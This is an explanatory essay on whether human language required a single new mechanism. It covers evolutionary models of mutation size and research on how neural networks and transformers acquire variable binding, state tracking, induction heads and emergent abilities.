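The argument from timing assumes that one large mutation is more likely than several smaller ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) tests this assumption by combining the probability that a beneficial mutation of a given size occurs with the probability that it then spreads to the whole population.

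They measured a mutation's size by its advantage, s. Someone with the mutation has on average 1 + s times as many offspring as someone without it, so an advantage of 1 means twice as many. A new mutation starts with a single carrier and can easily die out by bad luck even if it is useful. In a population of 1,500, its chance of spreading to everyone is close to

1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

De Boer and colleagues used a theory in which beneficial mutations become exponentially rarer as their advantage increases. Measurements from a virus suggested an average advantage between 1/53 and 1/37, but they used an average of 1/30 to avoid biasing the result against large mutations. The chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of at least s is then e^(−30s). The table gives both probabilities.

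| Advantage s | Chance that a beneficial mutation is at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 8,100 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.3 million | 33% |
| 1 | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

Large mutations are much more likely to spread than small ones, but this does not make up for their rarity. Of the beneficial mutations that spread to the whole population, only about one in 700 billion would have an advantage of 1 or more. The average advantage would be about 0.065, so it would take around 16 of them to reach a total advantage of 1. In nearly all of de Boer and colleagues' simulations, at least one of the mutations had an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. Smaller mutations take longer to spread, but several can spread at the same time.

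These figures depend heavily on the virus data, which may be a poor guide to humans. If the average advantage were 1/10 instead of 1/30, one beneficial mutation in 22,000 would have an advantage of 1 or more.

The calculation also concerns the size of a mutation's benefit, not the kind of change it makes. A mutation that let its carrier combine pairs with other pairs might lead to only 5% more offspring. It would be a discrete change in design, but an unremarkable mutation by the table's standards. So the calculation makes it very unlikely that one mutation brought the whole benefit of language, but leaves open whether Merge is indivisible.

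A lone mutant would also have had nobody to talk to. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation is far less likely to spread if its advantage depends on how many other people have it. This is a problem for theories in which language evolved gradually for communication. Berwick and Chomsky avoid this problem by supposing that Merge first helped people think.

### How small changes can add a mechanism

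Biologists know of several ways in which small genetic changes can produce a new mechanism.

Gene *duplication* is one way evolution can cross such a boundary. Mutation sometimes copies a whole gene, and while one copy does the original job, the other can change without harming the animal. Human colour vision arose partly in this way. Distant ancestors of apes and Old World monkeys had one gene for a pigment sensitive to middle and long wavelengths. Their descendants have two, and the pigments differ slightly, which helps people tell red fruit from green leaves. The pigments' sensitivities can diverge gradually, but the number of genes went from one to two in a single step.

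Evolution can also reuse an existing part. Bruce Bridgeman, another commentator on *Darwin's mistake*, suggests that language took over the brain's machinery for planning. This machinery turns a single goal into a sequence of actions, as when a chimpanzee piles up boxes to reach a banana. It could also turn a single idea into a sequence of words. The machinery may have needed little change, but something had to connect it to speech.

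Penn and colleagues propose a different kind of reuse, based on LISA, a computer model of analogy that Holyoak built with John Hummel. In LISA, groups of artificial neurons represent roles and the people who fill them. To represent "John loves Mary", the neurons for John fire in time with those for the lover, and the neurons for Mary with those for the beloved. To represent "Mary loves John", the same neurons fire in the opposite pairings. Many animals' brains use synchronised firing for other purposes, so human ancestors may have reused an existing mechanism to represent who fills which role.

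Two commentators, José Luis Bermúdez and Derek Bickerton, complained that the article mostly renames the ability it should explain. LISA does at least specify how binding could work, but Penn and colleagues accept that the idea is only a possibility until there is much more evidence. Such binding is hard to build into a neural network, so they suspect that other species are stuck in "local minima", designs from which every route to a better one carries too great a disadvantage.

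*Neutral* mutations, which neither help nor harm, can spread by chance. So if a mechanism needs two changes and neither is useful alone, one can spread first and the other can complete the mechanism when it occurs. Spreading by chance is slow. In a population of 1,500, a new neutral mutation has one chance in 3,000 of reaching everyone, and when it does, it takes about 6,000 generations on average, or at least 150,000 years. But the second mutation could occur before then, in any carrier of the first.

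A new part can also start with almost no influence and gradually gain more, like the hidden unit in the XOR network. Natural selection will strengthen such a part only if a weak version already helps, as a weak hidden unit does when small improvements raise the score.

| Route | What can change gradually | What stays discrete |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | how much the copies differ | the number of copies |
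| Reuse | how well the old part suits its new task | whether the new connection exists |
| Neutral change | how common a mutation is | the mutation that completes the mechanism |
| Weak new part | how much influence the part has | whether the part exists |

All four routes include a discrete step, but none needs a large one. Natural selection requires that the organisms at each stage survive and reproduce well enough, and organisms with a whole new part can do so if the part makes little difference at first.

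### Evolution inside a computer

Researchers can watch computer programs evolve, though they can't rerun the evolution of the brain. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami reported experiments with Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logical operations. The hardest was EQU, which checks whether two inputs are equal and is therefore the opposite of XOR. The only logical operation built into the system was NAND ("not both"), and the shortest known program for EQU needed 19 instructions.

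EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The successful programs performed EQU using pieces that their ancestors had used for simpler operations. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they occurred, and at least one of these was necessary for EQU. EQU appeared suddenly, when a mutation completed the program.

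The Avida experiment shows that evolution can gradually assemble a complicated program. However, the programs did not cross an expressive boundary, because they all used the same set of instructions, which could express EQU from the start.

NEAT, a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, adds structure to neural networks as they evolve. The networks start with no hidden units. A mutation can insert a new unit into an existing connection, with weights that leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged. Networks compete mainly with others of similar structure, which gives a new unit time to become useful. In 100 runs, NEAT always found a network that could compute XOR, after 32 generations on average.

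NEAT crossed a proven expressive boundary through small changes in behaviour when it evolved networks that compute XOR, which no network without a hidden unit can do. But its designers had provided a mutation that adds units, and they gave networks higher scores for getting closer to the right answers. Evolving animals may have neither such a mutation nor a reward for partial progress.

### Stages in the evolution of minds

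Several authors have divided the evolution of minds into stages. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished four kinds of creature by how they find out what works:

- *Darwinian* creatures adapt only by natural selection.
- *Skinnerian* creatures also learn from the results of their actions.
- *Popperian* creatures can try out an action in an internal model, so a bad idea can fail without killing them.
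- *Gregorian* creatures add language and what they learn from others.

The step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures is close to Sloman's step from reacting to deliberating. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have a similar five-stage scheme, from the first learning with nerve cells, through two kinds of learning by association, to imagination and finally symbols.

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) identifies a problem with defining stages by abilities. If a new ability was useful when it appeared, ordinary selection explains it and there is no need to call it a major transition. If it became useful only through what later species did with it, that benefit can't explain why it arose, because selection does not act on future benefits. Barron and colleagues instead propose five transitions, each defined as a change in how information flows through a nervous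 system that alters what can evolve afterwards.

| Architecture | Example | How information flows | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | hydra | locally, between sensors and muscles | simple learning, such as getting used to a stimulus |
| Centralized | flatworm | from the senses to a brain, then to the body | learning that combines several senses |
| Recurrent | insects | in loops, from later stages back to earlier ones | linking events separated in time |
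| Laminated | birds and mammals | through several looping systems at once | detailed prediction of the results of actions |
| Reflective | humans | under the control of representations of the flow itself | efficient use of symbolic language |

The last of these resembles Sloman's meta-management, because a reflective brain can change how it goes about a task. Barron and colleagues do not say whether the reflective brain came before or after language.

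They suggest that each architecture first spread because it did an old job more efficiently. A human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, so efficiency matters. Suppose an animal has to combine information from 20 successive moments. A network without loops needs a separate stage for each moment, while a network with a loop can use one stage 20 times. This one-step change in design might give the first animals with the loop no new abilities. But the loop can run for 200 moments as easily as for 20, whereas the network without loops would need 180 more stages, so new abilities come within reach of later mutations.

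A laminated brain also makes further change easier. Several of its pathways contribute to the same task, so one can take on a new function while the others continue to perform the old one, much as a spare copy of a gene can.

New architectures also have disadvantages. Networks with loops are harder to train, and damage that a nematode worm survives would cripple an animal with a more complex nervous system. Barron and colleagues therefore picture evolution as a branching tree instead of a ladder with humans at the top.

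*Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) also focuses on structure and applies a theory of structural complexity to the earliest steps in animal cognition. Biologists first used the idea of major transitions for new levels of organisation, such as cells and multicellular organisms. The paper argues that the idea should also cover changes that do not create a new kind of individual.

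Brains do not fossilise, so it is hard to check why any of these architectures spread. Barron and colleagues propose how the transitions could have happened, but the role of efficiency in particular still needs testing.

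## Can a neural network acquire the missing mechanism through training and scale?

Evolution can change the number of parts in a brain. Training usually changes only a network's weights, because its designers fix the number of units and layers beforehand. But a large network has many parts with no assigned job, and training might organise some of them into a mechanism that nobody designed, such as variable binding.

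### The systematicity argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks were the wrong kind of design for explaining thought. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. We would expect this of a system that builds thoughts out of symbols, because the same operation assembles both thoughts from the same symbols. But an engineer could build a network that represents one of these thoughts and not the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn held that networks leave systematicity unexplained.

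They posed a dilemma for defenders of networks. If a network has no structured symbols, it can't explain why thought is systematic. If it has them, it is only one way of implementing a symbol system, and the explanation lies in the symbols, much as a computer's program is a better explanation of what it does than its transistors are.

If a network came to implement structured symbols through training alone, it would have acquired the mechanism it lacked. This would still disappoint a psychologist who hoped that networks would replace symbols.

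In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks for systematicity by training them to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they chose the test commands at random, the networks got 99.8% right. They then trained the networks on "jump" only by itself and on other verbs in many combinations. On new commands such as "jump twice", even the best network got only about 1% right.

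In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results after training a transformer on a long series of small puzzles. They changed the meanings of the words between puzzles, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. It got 82% of new puzzles right, compared with 81% for people. A network given similar training made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands, but still failed completely on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

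These experiments tested behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns what is inside the network, and researchers have since begun to look there.

### Attention heads that handle roles

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its layers update these lists in turn. Parts called attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a *query* for the token it is updating, and a *key* and a *value* for each token it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies.

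Several heads can work together as a circuit. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and the model outputs "Mary".

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a circuit that handles abstract roles. They gave language models examples of a rule and asked for the last word of a new case:

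- moon, tree, moon
- cup, road, cup
- fish, lamp, ?

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "fish". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "lamp". The words are random, so knowing which words usually occur together does not help. Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, was right 95% of the time after two examples.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

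1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, match the third word of each example with an earlier one. They pass on mainly the earlier word's position, such as "first in the example", which amounts to its role.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use the roles in the earlier examples to predict the role of the missing word.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that fills this role in the new case and copy it.

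To test whether a head represents a word's role rather than the word itself, the researchers ran the model on two prompts and copied the head's output from the second run into the first, a method called activation patching. The first prompt had examples like "moon, tree, moon" and ended with "fish, lamp". The second had examples like "tree, moon, moon" and ended with "lamp, fish". The correct answer to both is "fish", but it has a different role in each. Copying information about the word should not change the first run's answer, while copying the role should push it towards "lamp". Copying the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads had the effect expected of role information.

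When Yang and colleagues disabled the most important heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the less important heads to get the same effect.

The heads' output also contained some information about the words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. But a classifier trained on this output for one set of words could tell ABA from ABB with more than 98% accuracy on entirely different words.

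### How widespread are these heads?

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three groups of heads. The older GPT-2 models did poorly, and Yang and colleagues found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them. The same three stages appeared when the models solved letter-string analogies and word analogies, though the word analogies relied partly on different heads.

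The GPT-2 results could mean that such mechanisms need a large model, a lot of training data, or both. A large model is probably not essential for simple cases. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template when trained on examples of such templates.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, examined how the circuit changes as a prompt includes more examples. Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four, and 99% after ten. Largely the same attention heads produced this behavior throughout, and their individual effects grew up to eightfold, which suggests that the added examples strengthened an existing mechanism rather than switching on a new one.

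Wessel then gave the model two words with no examples to show the rule, and it followed ABA 1% of the time. Copying in the output of 16 of its 208 attention heads from a run with ten examples raised this to 56%. Given the same two words, the model answered with the first word when the copied output came from an ABA run and the second when it came from an ABB run. The circuit was already in the weights, and the examples gave it a stronger signal.

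Wessel also tested whether the roles depend on the words that fill them, by copying the output of the symbolic induction heads between prompts with no words in common. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked as well as copying between prompts with the same words, with 83% accuracy on ABA either way. In Gemma 2-2B, it had 69% of the effect of copying between prompts with the same words, and in Qwen 3-4B about half. A variable in predicate logic does not depend on which object it stands for, so the roles in Gemma and Qwen only approximate variables.

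### Roles and fillers as numbers

A language model represents everything as lists of numbers, and it isn't obvious how such lists could have the structure of a sentence. Suppose the code for "cats" is 1 and the code for "dogs" is 2. If a network adds the two codes, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both give 3, and the information about who is chasing whom is lost.

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. The network gives each role its own code, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. It multiplies each word's code by the code for its role, then adds the results. If "cats" is 1 and "dogs" is 2, "cats chase dogs" becomes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2), while "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 1). To find the object, the network reads the second number. Realistic codes have hundreds or thousands of numbers but work the same way.

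McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether language models arrive at codes like this without anyone building them in. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's representation of the sentence's final full stop. They then replaced that representation with one calculated by a formula of Smolensky's type. For simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, the reconstructions were still perfect in all seven language models tested.

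They also replaced the representations inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks, and its behaviour stayed largely the same. By editing a representation, they could move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if the edited sentence had been its input. The formula also worked for words in roles that were missing from the examples used to derive it. For instance, it could represent a scientist as the subject even if "scientist" had appeared only as an object in those examples. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity.

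For complex sentences, the separate network made fewer mistakes with the formula's representations than with the model's own, which suggests that the model has this structure but in a noisy form. The roles that fitted best were positions in the word order, such as "third from the left and fourth from the right". Grammatical roles fitted less well, so these representations look more like a numbered list than a nested syntax tree.

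Yang and colleagues think their findings partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the networks seem to succeed by developing a form of symbol processing. But the findings count against the view that symbol processing has to be innate. They also don't fit neatly into either side of the original dilemma, since a network with noisy, partly abstract roles neither lacks symbols nor implements them exactly.

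### A mechanism spread over a hundred heads

Adding a single hidden unit allowed the XOR network to succeed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a mechanism in which no single part determines success. The model is given sentences followed by made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and has to label a new sentence.

In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads store the type of each sentence at the label that follows it. About 90 others compare the new sentence with these stored types and copy the labels that match. The model can therefore use the prompt like a memory, looking up a label by sentence type.

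No single head matters much, but disabling 20 heads from the second group together seriously harms the model's performance. When Gao and Gao disabled 17 of these 20 heads and quadrupled the output of the other three, the model recovered only part of the lost performance. Multiplying their output by eight made performance worse.

In a mechanism like this, training can make the memory more reliable by strengthening one head after another, so there may be no single step that adds a missing part.

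Gao and Gao also found that the number of weights is a poor guide to whether a model has the mechanism. The mechanism appears in Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, but a 1-billion-weight model from another family, OLMo-2, never developed the heads that look up labels and never learned the task.

### One link per layer

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, along with irrelevant lines, and the network has to find the value of z by following the chain from z to q to b to 8. It learned to follow chains of up to four links, with over 99.9% accuracy on programs it had not seen.

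The network learned to use the numbers stored at each token as a memory, without being given a table of variables. Heads in successive layers carry the value along the chain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes similar heads in a network that searches a tree. They move information up one level per layer, so it can travel several levels before the network answers.

A network that follows one link per layer will fail on chains with more links than it has layers. It might handle longer chains by following several links at once, but there seems to be a limit to how much this can help.

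### The five-cup problem

Suppose five cups, A to E, are in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time. The task is to give the final order.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| places 2 and 3 | C B E D A |

This is a *state-tracking* problem. Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a finite-state machine with 120 states can solve it for any number of swaps by processing one swap at a time.

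A system that works on all the swaps at once can combine them in pairs. With four swaps, it would work out the joint effect of the first two and, at the same time, that of the last two, then combine the results. Four swaps therefore take two rounds, eight take three and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, log n, but a transformer has the same number of layers however many swaps it is given.

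Computer scientists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. In the table, n is the input length, and the number of gates or steps may grow at most polynomially with n.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with any number of inputs | does a certain letter occur? |
| TC0 | the same, plus gates that detect whether most of their inputs are on | multiplying two numbers |
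| NC1 | gates with at most two inputs each, in a number of layers that grows with log n | the five-cup problem |
| P | any ordinary program that takes a polynomial number of steps | working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proven results about transformers. In the standard model, a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in about log n bits. Without writing intermediate steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0.

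David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most experts believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for every number of swaps. With four cups or fewer, the problem is in TC0, so the possible boundary lies between four cups and five, where a person would hardly notice a difference.

### What writing things down adds

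A language model using chain of thought writes intermediate text and reads it back before answering. In the five-cup problem, it can write the new order after each swap. It then needs only the latest order and the next swap to work out the following order, however many swaps came before.

What this adds depends on how many steps the model may write, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain:

| Steps of chain of thought | What the transformer can do |
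|---|---|
| none | nothing outside TC0 |
| about log n | nothing outside TC0 |
| about n | run any finite-state machine |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | run any program |

A few steps add little because the model can write only a small number of different texts. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the model writes ten steps, each a 0 or a 1. A circuit could examine all 1,024 possible texts at the same time, check which one the model would have written, and read off the answer. With 1,024 steps, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible texts, which is too many to examine this way.

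A long chain of thought can also take the place of a Turing machine's tape. The model can't erase what it has written, so at each step it adds a record of the symbol that the machine would write and the direction in which the machine would move. To read a cell, it adds up the past moves to find where the machine is, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

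### How firm are these limits?

The five-cup result depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which nobody has proved, unlike the proof that a single threshold unit can't compute XOR, which needs no unproven assumptions. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. If the two were equal, a fixed number of layers would be enough for every problem in P, and chain of thought would add much less than it seems to.

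There is a firmer result for transformers that store their numbers with a fixed number of digits. Without chain of thought, or with only log n steps of it, they stay within AC0, which provably excludes parity. But *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) cites a theorem that such transformers can imitate any circuit if they can write as many steps as it has gates and get slightly wider as inputs get longer. A parity circuit needs only about four gates per input bit, so a long enough chain of thought lets these transformers compute parity, which they provably can't do without it.

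*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original transformer design, in which one half reads the input and the other writes the output, with fixed precision and no information about the positions of tokens. Even when this model writes one token at a time, it can only recognise how many times each token occurs, up to some maximum. For example, it can check for exactly five a's, but not whether there are more a's than b's. If it never stops writing, it ends up repeating a cycle in which no token occurs twice. Writing tokens in a loop is therefore not enough by itself, because the network also needs to keep track of its position in what it has written.

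This limit may not matter in practice, because the proof is about tasks of unlimited length. An 80-layer model that needed four layers for each round of combining swaps could do 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. But training may not find this solution. Parity is in TC0, yet the transformers in Delétang and colleagues' experiments did not learn to compute it for inputs longer than those in training.

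### Can training find the step-by-step solution?

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer can acquire the missing mechanism through ordinary gradient-based training. It learns a rule for solving state-tracking problems one step at a time from worked examples that include every intermediate state. Some of these problems are as hard as the five-cup problem, so the trained network can probably do something that no fixed number of layers could do without writing down intermediate states.

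How well the rule extends to longer problems depends on the kind of problem. If a dial with six positions moves from 1 to 3, only one of the six possible turns could have caused this. But if the network has to track a ball under one of five cups, 24 of the 120 ways to rearrange the cups move the ball from the first place to the third. Many steps in the cup problem therefore look alike to the network, and its attention spreads over irrelevant ones. Huang and colleagues proved that a network trained on short dial problems can solve much longer ones, but one trained on short cup problems succeeds only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

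The network can then train itself by solving problems twice as long as before, learning from its own worked solutions, and doubling the length again. Going from 8 steps to 1,024 takes seven rounds. This works up to the maximum length the proof covers.

Engineers added the loop that feeds the network's output back to it, and people supplied the first worked examples to show it what an intermediate step looks like, so neither came from learning.

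### Loops that do not use words

A model can also repeat a computation without writing out its steps. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times, passing its internal numbers back to the first of those layers each time. Coconut works in steps, as chain of thought does, but feeds back a list of numbers instead of a word. Researchers call both approaches latent thought.

Xu and Sato compared latent thought with chain of thought. Chain of thought computes one intermediate result at a time, so the number of steps grows with the total amount of work. Latent thought can compute many results in each round of looping, so the number of rounds grows only with the longest sequence in which each result depends on the previous one. For 1,024 swaps of five cups, chain of thought needs about 1,000 written steps, while latent thought needs only around ten rounds. However, the network must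 be large enough to hold all the results of a round at once.

Chain of thought also has an advantage over latent thought. Because a language model can choose its words at random, it can produce many different attempts and use them to estimate, for example, how many solutions a puzzle has. Xu and Sato show that, under standard assumptions, latent thought without randomness cannot always do this.

Recurrent networks have a loop built in, because they update a memory after every token. Older ones are slow to train, since each update depends on the result of the one before. Newer designs use simpler updates that a computer can process in parallel, but this simplification restricts what they can compute. William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that several popular designs of this type are limited to TC0, like transformers.

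Parity shows how small the missing mechanism can be. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 for every input that is 1. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1, and the final minus sign means that an odd number of inputs were 1. Many of these designs only allowed multipliers between 0 and 1, so the memory could shrink but never change sign. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that with finite precision and only positive multipliers, such networks can't compute parity at every length. Allowing negative multipliers removes this obstacle without adding any components.

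Some language models combine both approaches. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, released in 2025, have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers keep a running summary of the text, and the attention layers can still look up exact words from much earlier in it.

### Do mechanisms form suddenly?

The most studied mechanism in transformers is the *induction head*, which continues an earlier pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" occurs early in a text, the head helps the model predict "Dalloway" when "Mrs" appears again. This requires two heads in different layers. One records at each token which token came before it. The other finds a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies it. Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads are mostly different heads from these.

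Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form in a short period early in training. In that period, the models also become much better at using earlier parts of a text, and their error curve has a visible bump.

A change this fast can happen without a sudden jump in the weights. Suppose a mechanism has two parts that are useless without each other, so that its strength is the product of their strengths. Training improves each part at a rate proportional to the other's strength, and slows down as the mechanism approaches full strength. If both parts start at 1% of full strength, the mechanism starts at 0.01% and grows as follows.

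| Training time | Strength of the mechanism |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 7 | 99% |

Most of the growth happens between times 3 and 6. Before that, the mechanism grows about sevenfold per unit of time, but from such a low level that a test would barely detect it. If both parts started at exactly zero, neither would grow.

*Grokking*, by Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI, reports an even more striking late improvement. Small networks trained on arithmetic could memorise all their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too.

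Neel Nanda and colleagues explained one such case in 2023. They taught a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, training it on 30% of the possible pairs. The network learned to treat numbers as angles, like the hours on a 113-hour clock, and to add them by combining rotations. They could therefore measure how well the network would do if it used only these rotations.

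The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 steps. The rotations that make up the new mechanism then grew steadily until about step 9,400, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance improved suddenly only afterwards, when a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

Wu and colleagues' network also improved in two jumps. Its accuracy rose from 12% to 56% early in training, when it learned to give the number in the first or second line of the program. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Accuracy reached 99% much later, when the network learned to follow the chains. Both jumps were over 40 points, but only the later one brought a general way of binding variables. That jump was less sudden than it looks on a graph, happening somewhere between steps 14,000 and 34,000.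 The network kept its shortcut afterwards and overrode it only when necessary.

When a mechanism has several parts, some have to come before others. Gao and Gao found that OLMo-2 models first learned to copy a repeated label, then to refrain from copying when no label had occurred twice, and then to match sentences by type. This order makes sense, since refraining from copying is useful only once a model can copy.

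### What the design had to supply

Induction heads also show that what training can produce depends on the architecture. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer transformers never develop them, because the mechanism needs two heads working one after the other. Clayton Sanford and colleagues proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the same job. Olsson and colleagues also tested a slightly different design, in which each token's key could include some of the previous token's key. With this change, a single layer was enough, and the sudden improvement appeared in one-layer models too.

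The symbol-like heads also rely on built-in features. Yang and colleagues point out that every transformer can compare tokens through queries and keys, and that the keys used for searching are separate from the values retrieved. This separation lets a head search for a role and retrieve the word that fills it. A transformer also stores information about each token separately, so it can attach a role to one word without disturbing the others. It is not yet known how much these features contribute.

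| Ability | What the design supplies | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | two attention layers, or a link to the previous token | heads that record and match tokens |
| Attaching roles to words | a place for each token, and keys separate from values | heads that use these for roles |
| Tracking five cups for any number of swaps | a loop, and a way to find the current step | the rule for a single swap |
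| Parity in a simple recurrent layer | multipliers that can be negative | when to change the sign |

Gao and Gao make a similar distinction within their circuit. Some features follow from how attention works, so they expect them in every transformer that can do the task. For example, a head has to direct its attention somewhere even when nothing matches, so some token, usually the first in the prompt, absorbs the unused attention. Other features, such as which heads do each job and how many there are, differ between models.

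The training objective also matters. Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch on their labelling task, and it developed the same main parts as the large models. But it did not learn to avoid copying a label when none had been repeated unless training penalised such copying.

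## Do measured capabilities jump when the design changes?

Researchers can watch a mechanism form inside a small network, but for the history of AI as a whole they mostly have test scores. If new mechanisms matter as much as Sloman thought, we might expect those scores to jump visibly when an important one arrives.

### What a new mechanism could look like in the record

A new design could raise scores once, after which progress continues at the old rate. It could also speed up progress without raising scores at first, or cause no visible break. The table compares a one-off rise with faster progress in a field where the best score used to rise by 10 points a year.

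| Years after the change | Old trend | One-off rise of 8 points | Slope steeper by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 108 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 118 | 115 |
| 2 | 120 | 128 | 130 |
| 3 | 130 | 138 | 145 |

The one-off rise is visible immediately. The steeper slope has added only 5 points after a year, and two models of the same generation might easily differ by that much. By the third year, the steeper slope has added more than the one-off rise.

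Averaging across companies can also hide a real change of design. If ten companies adopt a new mechanism one after another over three years, each company's scores may jump while the industry average climbs smoothly.

The first version of a mechanism is often weak. Attention appeared in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks that translated text. The transformer, which keeps attention but drops recurrence, came three years later. Its first version beat the previous best English–German translation score by about two points on a 100-point scale.

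Averaging over tasks also hides changes. If a mechanism raises the score on one of 20 tasks from 10% to 90% and doesn't affect the others, the average rises by only 4 points.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to sudden rises in language models' scores. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at that size. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from the smaller models.

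Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p¹⁰. In the table, each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step.

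| Training compute | Errors per step | Steps right out of 10 | Ten-step answers right | Thirty-step answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.0 | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 20% | 8.0 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 | 35% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 9.5 | 60% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 9.75 | 78% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 9.9 | 88% | 69% |

The error rate falls by the same factor in every row. Even the smallest model scores 60% when each correct step earns credit, but it scores almost nothing when only complete answers count. The thirty-step task seems to emerge at a larger scale than the ten-step task, although both depend on the same skill.

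When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

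Small tests add to the effect. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually solve none out of a hundred, so it looks no better than a model that can't solve any.

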